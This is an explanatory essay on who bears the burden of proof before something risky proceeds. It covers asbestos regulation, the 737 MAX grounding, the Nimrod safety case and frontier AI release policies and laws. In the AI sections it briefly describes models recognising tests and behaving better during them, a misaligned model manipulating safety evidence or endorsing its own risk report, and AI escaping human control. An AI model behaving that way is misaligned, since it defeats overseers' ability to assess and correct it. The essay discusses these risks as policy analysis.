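The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let about 62,000 existing chemicals stay on the market unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could show that one posed an "unreasonable risk". The agency had trouble getting evidence because it could order a company to test a chemical only after showing that the chemical might pose such a risk or that large amounts of it were reaching people or the environment. This tended to protect companies that had never tested their products.

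The EPA should have found it easy to justify banning asbestos. It started work on a ban in 1979, and its expert panel reviewed more than a hundred studies. The agency concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure, and in 1989 it banned almost all asbestos products in three stages. It estimated that the ban would cost $450 million to $800 million and save 202 lives, or 148 if future benefits were discounted. Manufacturers challenged the ban in court.

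In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit threw out most of the EPA's asbestos ban without disputing that asbestos is dangerous. The law required the EPA to use the "least burdensome" rule that would reduce the risk enough, but the agency had compared a total ban only with taking no further action. The court held that by choosing the harshest remedy, the EPA had taken on "the toughest burden" and had to show that labels, stricter workplace rules and every other milder option would be inadequate.

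Some of the court's criticisms were fair. The EPA expected its ban on asbestos pipe to save about three lives at a cost of $128 million to $227 million. It had also refused to consider the harm from substitutes, although some were known carcinogens. But the court faulted the agency for counting only the lives it would save by 2000 and then citing later ones it hadn't counted. Asbestos diseases take decades to develop, so the estimate of 148 lives was probably much too low. The EPA lost partly because it had understated its case.

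The EPA argued that it could safely ban products that had no substitute yet, because manufacturers could apply for a waiver if none appeared. The court replied that this differed from leaving the products alone, because it moved the burden of proof to the manufacturer, who would have to convince the EPA.

Critics called for a new law, but Nakayama (1992), in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, rejected their complaints. The court had only sent the rule back for more work, so the EPA could have done the missing calculations and tried again. Instead, according to Rothschild (2024), it never again tried to ban a chemical under the existing law, which came to be seen as a "dead letter", and most chemicals went untested. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals that the EPA had ever restricted under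 the act. One of them was PCBs, which Congress had singled out in the act.

The harm from this is harder to measure than the number of bans. American asbestos use fell by more than 99 percent from its 1973 peak anyway, because workplace limits and lawsuits drove companies away from it. The burden of proof for a ban matters less when victims can sue afterwards, but they can do so only if they can trace their illness to a product. That is much easier with asbestos than with most chemicals, because one of the cancers it causes is rare in people who were never exposed.

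In 2016 Congress dropped the "least burdensome" requirement, told the EPA to judge risks without considering costs, and let it order tests without first showing a possible danger. The agency still considers costs when it chooses how to restrict a chemical. A company now needs a finding from the EPA before it can sell a new chemical. Existing chemicals stay on the market until the EPA shows an unreasonable risk, so for them Congress lowered the standard but left the burden on the agency. The lower standard helped the EPA ban chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that companies still imported, in March 2024, 35 years after its first attempt.

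### The Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019

Airliners fall under both kinds of rule. The maker of a new airliner must show that it meets the regulator's requirements. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told Congress in its testimony *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) that it identifies all the safety standards and makes all the key decisions. Once certified, an airliner can keep flying unless someone finds a reason to ground it.

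On 29 October 2018 a nearly new 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia soon after takeoff, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 another crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa and killed 157. Nobody had yet read the second plane's flight recorders. Regulators then made opposite decisions on much the same evidence:

- **11 March:** China grounded the aircraft, pointing out that both planes were newly delivered and had crashed shortly after takeoff. Indonesia also grounded it. The FAA said the plane was airworthy, Claims Journal's *FAA Says Boeing 737 Max is Airworthy Despite 2nd Crash* (2019) reported.
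- **12 March:** The European Union's regulator suspended flights because it could not rule out that the crashes had similar causes. The FAA said its review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft".
- **13 March:** The FAA grounded it.

Britain's regulator, which also acted on 12 March, said it did not have enough information from the flight recorder. The FAA lacked the same information but decided not to ground the plane. It said no other authority had given it data that would justify acting, according to World of Aviation's *US FAA says no basis to ground Boeing 737 MAX* (2019). Insurance Journal's *U.S. FAA Reaffirms Safety of Boeing 737 Max as Groundings Continue* (2019) reported that more than 40 countries had grounded the plane by then. Those countries had not claimed to have such data, and were grounding the plane because they lacked it.

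The MAX had two fatal crashes in roughly its first half million flights. If a modern jet normally has one fatal crash in five million flights, the chance of two or more in half a million is about 0.5 percent. That is a good reason to suspect a shared cause, but it isn't proof, because with enough types of aircraft in service, one of them will eventually have several crashes by chance.

After the first crash, the FAA's own engineers had estimated that without a fix the MAX could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency had told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

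When the FAA changed its mind and grounded the 737 MAX, it didn't wait for proof. Its *Statement On The Temporary Grounding Of Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2019) cited new evidence from the crash site and refined satellite data on the flight path. In the emergency order, the FAA (2019) wrote that similarities between the accidents justified investigating "the possibility of a shared cause". This was close to the reason the Europeans had given a day earlier, but the FAA wanted the suspicion to rest on measurements, much as Marshall had wanted numbers from Boisjoly. Boeing (2019) recommended suspending flights of all 371 aircraft "out of an abundance of caution" while saying it had full confidence in them.

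No MAX crashed during the two days the FAA hesitated, so the delay did no identifiable harm. In the agency's defense, a grounding is easier to start than to end. The MAX stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months because Boeing now had to show that it was safe. After lifting the order in November 2020, the FAA still had to approve each airline's revised pilot training, and it alone could certify each new MAX built since the grounding. A regulator who expects all this will think harder before grounding a plane than one who expects the grounding to last a couple of days.

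Investigators traced both crashes to software that pushed the plane's nose down when a single faulty sensor gave it bad readings. Boeing had the burden of proof when it took that software through certification in 2017, and it met that burden partly by assuming that pilots would recognize the problem and react within seconds.

### The Nimrod safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The operator or maker has to write it, so they bear the burden of proving safety, as Boisjoly and McDonald thought they should. From September 2002, British regulations required one for every type of military aircraft, including the Nimrod, a reconnaissance plane that had been in service since 1969.

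On 2 September 2006, the Nimrod aircraft XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan just after refueling in midair, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had leaked or overflowed onto a very hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case that had taken four years and cost more than £400,000, but *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that a competent one would have identified the danger and prevented the accident. In a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

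The people writing the case therefore treated it as paperwork. Haddon-Cave found that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified". The fire hazard that destroyed XV230 was among them. BAE did not tell the Ministry of Defence how much was unfinished, and the ministry's project team did not read the reports carefully enough to notice. The team later classed the fire hazard as "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

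Haddon-Cave, by then a judge, returned to the subject in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). He recalled that the ministry had signed off the case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Hardly anyone at the Nimrod's home base knew the document existed. He also quoted a list of common traps by Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at York University. The booster joint's paperwork fits one of them, the "apologetic safety case", in which the writer admits that something doesn't quite work as intended and then explains why it's OK.

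The rules required the Nimrod's operators to prove that it was safe, but nobody would have grounded it over an unfinished safety case. The plane flew throughout the four years of drafting and kept flying after BAE handed over a case with two-fifths of the hazards still open. In practice, the default was to fly, as it had been for Challenger, and the safety case made it look as though the plane had been proved safe.

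Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable". But he wanted the military to write them itself, keep them short and rename them "risk cases", so that the writers would look for dangers instead of assuming safety.

### Leveson's objections

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, doubts that better habits would be enough. Her paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) became the best-known critique of safety cases, and Leveson (2014) summarized it in a post to an engineers' mailing list. People who argue that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that supports them, and she thinks reviewers have the same bias. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce.

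Her second objection is that if each company can choose its own form of argument, a regulator needs experts in all of them. She had asked a European regulator how his agency could check companies' risk calculations when, as he admitted, its staff could not understand the designs, and he had no answer. Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as offshore oil rigs, while the United States had about 60 for 3,500 installations, or one for every 58. She argued that with so few inspectors, American regulators would accept arguments that merely sounded good.

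She also saw no good evidence that safety cases work better than detailed rules, and pointed out that civil aviation, with one of the best safety records of any industry, relies on rules. The MAX crashes five years later weakened that example, though flying remained very safe by historical standards. The crashes better fit her argument in *Certification of Safety-Critical Systems* (Leveson and Thomas, 2023) that in many software accidents the software did exactly what its designers had asked, but they had asked for the wrong thing. A company can therefore prove that a system meets its requirements without learning that the requirements are dangerous.

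Peter Wilkinson helped regulate Britain's offshore industry after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. In a review of Leveson's paper, he objected that she had relied too heavily on the Nimrod safety case, which he considered a badly flawed version of the method. In Britain and Australia, he wrote, a well-paid and independent regulator challenges each offshore safety case, which remedies the bias of whoever wrote it. He also noted that detailed rules rest on an untested claim that anyone who follows them will be safe.

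Wilkinson cited a 2003 review that found good support for the idea that safety cases help companies identify hazards, in some instances by making them examine their operations systematically for the first time. But he conceded Leveson's point that major disasters are rare and it is hard to show that a safety case prevented one. Both also think the method fails without a strong regulator, and they disagree mainly about how often countries will pay for one.

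*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) accepts much of the criticism and recommends that safety case authors also explain why a system might be *unsafe*. That should help, though an author whose employer wants approval will probably still argue more enthusiastically that the system is safe. Kelly's list suggests giving the jobs of building the argument and attacking it to people with different skills.

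### The precautionary principle and its critics

The precautionary principle is the best-known general argument for acting against a danger before anyone has proved it, but its versions differ in what they require. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, concerns the standard of proof. It says that where damage could be serious or irreversible, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Under that rule, a government could still have to produce some evidence of danger. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and environmentalists issued in 1998, goes further and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

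The European Union built part of the stronger version into its chemicals law, which took effect in 2007. Companies can't sell more than a small quantity of a chemical there without registering data about it, and by the 2018 deadline they had registered more than 20,000 chemicals. European authorities generally still have to show an unacceptable risk before they restrict one. Requiring companies to supply data, even while regulators still had to justify a ban, would have solved much of the EPA's problem with untested chemicals.

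In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Cass Sunstein argued that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. Banning a drug may kill patients it would have saved. Closing nuclear plants removes the risk of a meltdown, but utilities may burn more coal. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that extra air pollution from Germany's nuclear phase-out was killing about 1,100 people a year. Sunstein thinks people find the principle helpful only because they overlook some dangers, usually familiar ones and lost benefits. The Fifth Circuit had made a similar objection to the asbestos ban when it asked about carcinogenic substitutes.

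In reply, the philosopher Daniel Steel proposes that a precaution is acceptable only if the same version of the principle, at the same standard of proof, would not also rule it out. Closing the reactors might fail that test, because the evidence that coal smoke kills people is much stronger than the evidence that a given reactor will melt down. Delaying the Challenger launch until a warmer day passes easily, because nobody had even a speculative account of how the delay would kill seven people.

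Another reply limits the reversal to severe and irreversible harms. Sunstein himself accepts special precautions against catastrophe. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner set out three conditions for guarding against the worst case: decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gaining more than the cautious option would give them, and the risky option could lead to an outcome they can't accept. The Challenger launch came close to meeting all three. The engineers could not quantify the danger, NASA had little to gain by launching a day sooner, and the crew could die.

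The limit works less well for medicine, because a patient who dies waiting for a drug has also suffered a severe and irreversible harm. Caution doesn't secure an acceptable outcome for someone with a fatal disease and no treatment. The FDA changes the default for some of these patients. Seriously ill people with no good alternative can ask to take an unapproved drug, and the agency allows about 99 percent of the requests it receives. The drug's maker has to agree to supply it, and must still finish the trials before selling it to everyone else.

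## Who must prove what before an AI model is released or stopped

In the United States and the European Union, a company can release a new AI model without a regulator's permission. That includes frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. If nobody proves a model safe or dangerous, it goes on sale, much as existing chemicals stayed on sale under the 1976 act. Most of the pressure to prove a model safe before release comes from developers' own policies.

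| | If nobody proves anything | Who supplies the evidence | Standard of proof | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's policy, July 2026** | Anthropic can go ahead, except in two situations where it has promised to delay | Anthropic | A "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is contained | Its chief executive and one other officer, sometimes with the board |
| **OpenAI's framework, April 2025** | A model past a danger threshold waits for safeguards | OpenAI | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | OpenAI's leadership |
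| **Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025** | A model past a danger threshold waits for a safety case | Google DeepMind | A safety case that the company finds adequate | An internal governance body |
| **California, New York and Illinois laws** | The model goes on sale | The developer, which must publish its safety plans and report incidents | None for release | The developer |
| **EU AI Act** | The model goes on sale | The developer assesses the risks, but the European Commission must justify restricting a model | "Serious and substantiated concern" to demand safeguards | The Commission, subject to the courts |

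### The danger Anthropic could not rule out

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The introduction to the second version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), describes the original as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter levels for more dangerous models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, notes that Anthropic had promised to pause if it couldn't put the right safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, which made stopping the default on paper.

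The 2024 version made the burden of proof more explicit. Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and required an "affirmative case" that each model was far enough from the danger thresholds. If the evidence was inconclusive, the model would need the stronger safeguards.

In May 2025, Anthropic applied its next level of safeguards, ASL-3, to a model called Claude Opus 4. One threshold for ASL-3 was whether a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it applied the safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule it out, as it had for every earlier model. The safeguards included automatic filters to block help with such weapons and tighter security for the model's *weights*, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Under a similar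 rule for the Challenger launch, Boisjoly would have needed to show only that nobody could rule out a leak at 29°F.

But the doubt about Opus 4 didn't stop the launch. Anthropic had been preparing the safeguards for months and announced them the day it released the model. It is easier for a company to act on a doubt when it only has to add some filters and can still release the product.

Eight days earlier, Anthropic had also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who wanted to steal the weights. It argued that the weapons danger came from many people getting access to an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeated the filters than through theft. That may be right, but Anthropic wrote the standard, relaxed it, and then judged itself compliant.

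### From a promise to pause to a "strong argument"

Anthropic's policy also required a written case about the risk of sabotage once a model could fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold. But it admitted that confidently ruling out that the model had crossed it was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like, so it published a report on sabotage risk anyway. That was a sensible way to handle the doubt, and it did not require holding back the model.

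Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" at each danger threshold that catastrophe is unlikely, but Anthropic no longer promises to meet that standard regardless of what its competitors do. The company argues that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development and the world could end up less safe.

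Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving what it calls "highly capable" models:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

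Anyone at Anthropic who wants to invoke these promises must first produce evidence about other companies, and Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. When the evidence is inconclusive, the promise to delay doesn't apply. This partly shifts the burden of proof from those who want to go ahead to those who want to stop, though Anthropic can still pause for other reasons and writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so.

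The threshold for "highly capable" is also demanding. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice its previous rate and automated research is a plausible cause. For example, if a year's progress normally made AI development 9 times more effective, doubling the rate would make it about 81 times more effective. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a model would not meet the second test if AI greatly accelerated research but other obstacles kept overall progress at its usual speed. It also acknowledged that the threshold had proven hard to define.

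Anthropic must still publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the report is adequate. If its argument depends heavily on competitors being just as dangerous, the board and an independent trust that helps oversee the company must approve it too. In some cases outside experts also review the report, and their criticism can embarrass the company, but they can't veto its decision. They receive the report only after the chief executive has approved it, and they usually have 30 days to comment.

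Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is structured like a safety case, with numbered claims and evidence for each. Much of it concerns *misalignment*, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic claims that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". It relies less on its ability to contain such a model, because it considers catastrophic harm in that case only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

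Part of the evidence that hidden misalignment is unlikely comes from experience with earlier models. This resembles the argument from 24 safe shuttle flights, but Anthropic doesn't rely on it alone, and it acknowledges the weakness that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. It also acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, a problem that didn't arise with O-rings because they couldn't detect an inspection and perform better during it.

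### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, dates from December 2023. The April 2025 version set two thresholds, High and Critical, for abilities that could help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or AI improving itself. It required adequate safeguards before OpenAI released a High model, and during development as well for a Critical model. OpenAI also committed to halt further development at the Critical threshold until it had worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

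On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert judgment. Doubt was again enough to trigger a response, which Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) described as a lockdown.

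OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the warning. By then it had concluded that Astra did reach the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

The rating changed the conditions of release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation, more monitoring, and encryption of the model's checkpoints (saved copies of the model). Shortly before the release, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers at first, and then extend access for defensive use.

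OpenAI gave Astra its highest danger rating and still released it, but the rating changed what the company had to prove. OpenAI could argue that a weaker model was unable to carry out a serious cyberattack. Astra was able to, so OpenAI had to argue that its safeguards would stop people from using that ability. I think this is much harder to argue, because safeguards have to hold against everyone who tries to get around them, including people using methods the testers never thought of.

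OpenAI also judges its own argument. Under its April 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees both. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly admit that it is relaxing its requirements, and judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

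Google DeepMind relies most explicitly on safety cases. Its framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could do severe harm without safeguards. Under the September 2025 version, a model that reached one could be released only after an internal governance body found its safety case adequate. Google DeepMind extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. This is useful because a model can do damage inside a company before any customer sees it. But no outside regulator can reject the safety case, and the Nimrod showed that a safety case offers little protection when nobody independent reads it carefully.

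### Delays that needed no evidence of danger

In November 2026 Anthropic announced several delays that its policy had not clearly required. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to secure the weights and improve its work on alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the postponement. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, adds that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

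These delays show that a company can stop without anyone proving danger, even in a competitive market. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and will decide when to end it.

Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. The waiting period is meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models build better AI models with little human involvement.

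A waiting period assigns no burden of proof, because it starts without anyone having to show that the model is dangerous and ends without anyone having to show that it is safe. It helps only if people use the time to look for problems, and 14 days may not be long enough to find them. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if AI escapes human control after six more generations, the policy would delay that by 84 days. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop unconditionally. Amodei in effect replies to this view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calling a stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build it first and because he believes it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

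He would like the law to impose a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. During the first 60 days, the default would be to hold the model back from this kind of research. After that, the agency would have to act to extend the delay, and whether it could do so would depend on what evidence the law required it to produce.

### Duties to report and powers to stop

Three American states have laws on frontier AI, and none requires a developer to prove a model safe before release. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. The law also protects employees who report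 dangers.

SB 53 gives the companies' own policies some legal force, because the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its published framework. But the developer writes the framework, so it can avoid a violation by promising less. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for the law, so a change to its Responsible Scaling Policy does not always change its legal duties.

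In 2024 California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have banned the release of a powerful model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or enable a disaster. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature included a comparable ban in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that replaced the ban with duties closer to those in California's current law. From January 2027 large developers in New York will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

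Illinois has gone further in checking the evidence. In July 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster described the state's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law also takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start in 2028. An audit can reveal that a company broke its own rules, which Anthropic's or OpenAI's internal reviewers might be slow to admit, but it doesn't give the auditor power to hold back a model.

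Reporting duties can still affect decisions about release. Journalists, customers and courts can check a public risk assessment, so a company may hesitate to publish a weak one. A duty to report incidents is less useful for preventing the first disaster, because it applies only after something has gone wrong.

The European Union can stop a model, although it normally uses other means first. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can demand information, test a model itself, and require safeguards if its evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a large-scale risk. If necessary, it can require a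 developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission must therefore justify a restriction, but the standard seems well below proof that a disaster will happen. The Commission can also get its own evidence, unlike the EPA, which for 40 years had to show a possible danger before it could order a test. In a recall, a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't retrieve copies of weights it has published.

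The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act, comes closer to requiring proof of safety. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they find its large-scale risks acceptable, and to send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model before they release it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed. The developer still decides first, because it doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to agree with the report.

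### Two bills in Congress

In June 2026 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the US government to have a power, like the Commission's, to stop or discourage the release of any model that carried a "significant risk" of catastrophe. Anthropic also wanted developers to face mandatory testing for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

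The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress that autumn set a tougher standard for blocking a model. Politico published the confidential draft in October. The Next Web reported that the government would have to show a court that the model posed an *imminent* catastrophic risk. The government would bear the burden of proof, and the model could stay on sale unless the court was persuaded.

Imminence is a demanding test for AI risks. If a model could help a small group make a biological weapon, but the group would need a year to do it, the risk might be very large without being imminent. By the time it was imminent, switching off the model might not help. The FAA could ground the 737 MAX because of "the possibility of a shared cause" between two crashes. That reason would almost certainly not be enough under Anthropic's draft.

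The draft had a defensible purpose, since Anthropic had also warned in June against giving regulators overly broad powers. An agency that could block any model on a vague suspicion might do so for political reasons or to protect a favored company, and a court would be a check on that. But the bill could have kept the court's role and set a lower standard, such as the "significant risk" in Anthropic's proposal.

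In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a commentary on the leak, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the draft as a variation on the Frontier Act, apparently the main rival bill, that is stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Safety advocates told reporters that Anthropic's bill was weaker than the main bill before Congress. One complaint was that it would not require evaluators to have a license. Without that requirement, a developer could shop around for a friendly evaluator. Mowshowitz was unsure that the bill was better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthropic said that part was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

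Amodei's November essay moved away from the draft on this point. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Liability gives a developer a reason to be careful, but in an ordinary negligence case the victim has to prove fault, and can do so only after the harm has happened.

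Amodei proposed risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Their access could be a substantial improvement because outsiders would no longer depend on the developer to choose which evidence to show them. They would still need someone with the power to act on their findings.

### Affirmative safety and AI safety cases

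In a 2024 paper, Akash Wasil, Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed going further and changing the default. Under their approach, called *affirmative safety*, a company developing high-risk AI would have to stop or change what it was doing unless it could show that its activities kept certain dangers below limits set by a regulator. This is roughly how the FDA treats a new drug, except that the duty could begin while the company was still building the product.

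The paper describes several kinds of evidence a developer could offer. *Behavioral* evidence comes from testing what a model does, and *cognitive* evidence from examining what happens inside it. *Developmental* evidence concerns how the company trained it. The regulator would also look at the company itself, including its security, safety culture and emergency plans. A model that had learned to behave well during tests might pass the behavioral part, so the other evidence is meant to make that failure easier to detect.

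A separate 2024 paper by Clymer and colleagues set out four arguments that an AI safety case could use:

1. **Inability:** the model is not capable of causing a catastrophe.
2. **Control:** it might be capable, but safeguards would stop it.
3. **Trustworthiness:** it could get past the safeguards, but it would not cause a catastrophe.
4. **Deference:** credible AI advisers judge that the model is safe.

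The first is the easiest to test, but developers can no longer rely on it once their models become capable enough. OpenAI could no longer use it for serious cyberattacks when Astra reached the Critical threshold. Anthropic's August report uses versions of the first three and includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. I would give that review very little weight as evidence that Claude is safe, since a misaligned model could have reasons to approve the report. Anthropic's policy acknowledges the general problem and recommends "very high evidentiary standards" once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, because the models might have manipulated the evidence.

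Under affirmative safety, a regulator would set the acceptable level of risk and decide whether the developer had met it. In the company frameworks, the developer does both. These frameworks use much of the language of safety cases, but a company that writes a strong argument for its own approval has taken on only part of the burden of proof, because it still doesn't have to persuade anyone who could refuse.

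### A ban until scientists agree

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing *superintelligence*, meaning AI that would greatly outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did public figures as different as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

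The statement puts the burden of proof entirely on those who want to build superintelligence and sets a very high standard. Drug makers have to persuade a regulator, but they don't need a broad consensus of scientists. A sizable minority of experts could keep the ban in place indefinitely by remaining unconvinced, even if they had no specific objection that a developer could answer. People who think superintelligence could kill everyone may consider that reasonable.

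Public buy-in is a separate requirement, since a proof of safety would not show that people wanted the technology. The statement also does not specify who would decide whether either condition had been met. A single sentence can reasonably omit this, but a law would have to specify it, along with how to determine when a model was close enough to superintelligence for the ban to apply.

### Limits that loosen with proof

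OpenAI proposed a less absolute version on 30 November 2026. In *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that developers would have to show that their safeguards worked before crossing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

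Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it was far beyond their understanding. Their argument adds a requirement to the usual safety case, because a developer who proved that a model had good goals might still have to hold it back.

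To apply a limit like this, developers need a way to measure a model's capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers meaning better predictions. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its *loss* is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each correct piece, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of 1 in 10 would have a loss of about 2.3 and a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

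In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Pachocki as saying that perplexity could let developers compare models and could inform shared safety standards. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures even though they would show competitors where the company stood. He proposed that each developer commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone.

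The advantage of a written limit over a general duty to be careful is that an employee who thinks a model is too dangerous can point to the number, without having to win an argument about what the model might do. McDonald and Boisjoly had no such number for how cold an O-ring could safely get.

The limit helps only if it measures the right thing. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's figures in response and offered to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) he objected that loss leaves out the second stage of training, *reinforcement learning*, in which models learn by trial and error to solve scientific problems, write code and act as assistants. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored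 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

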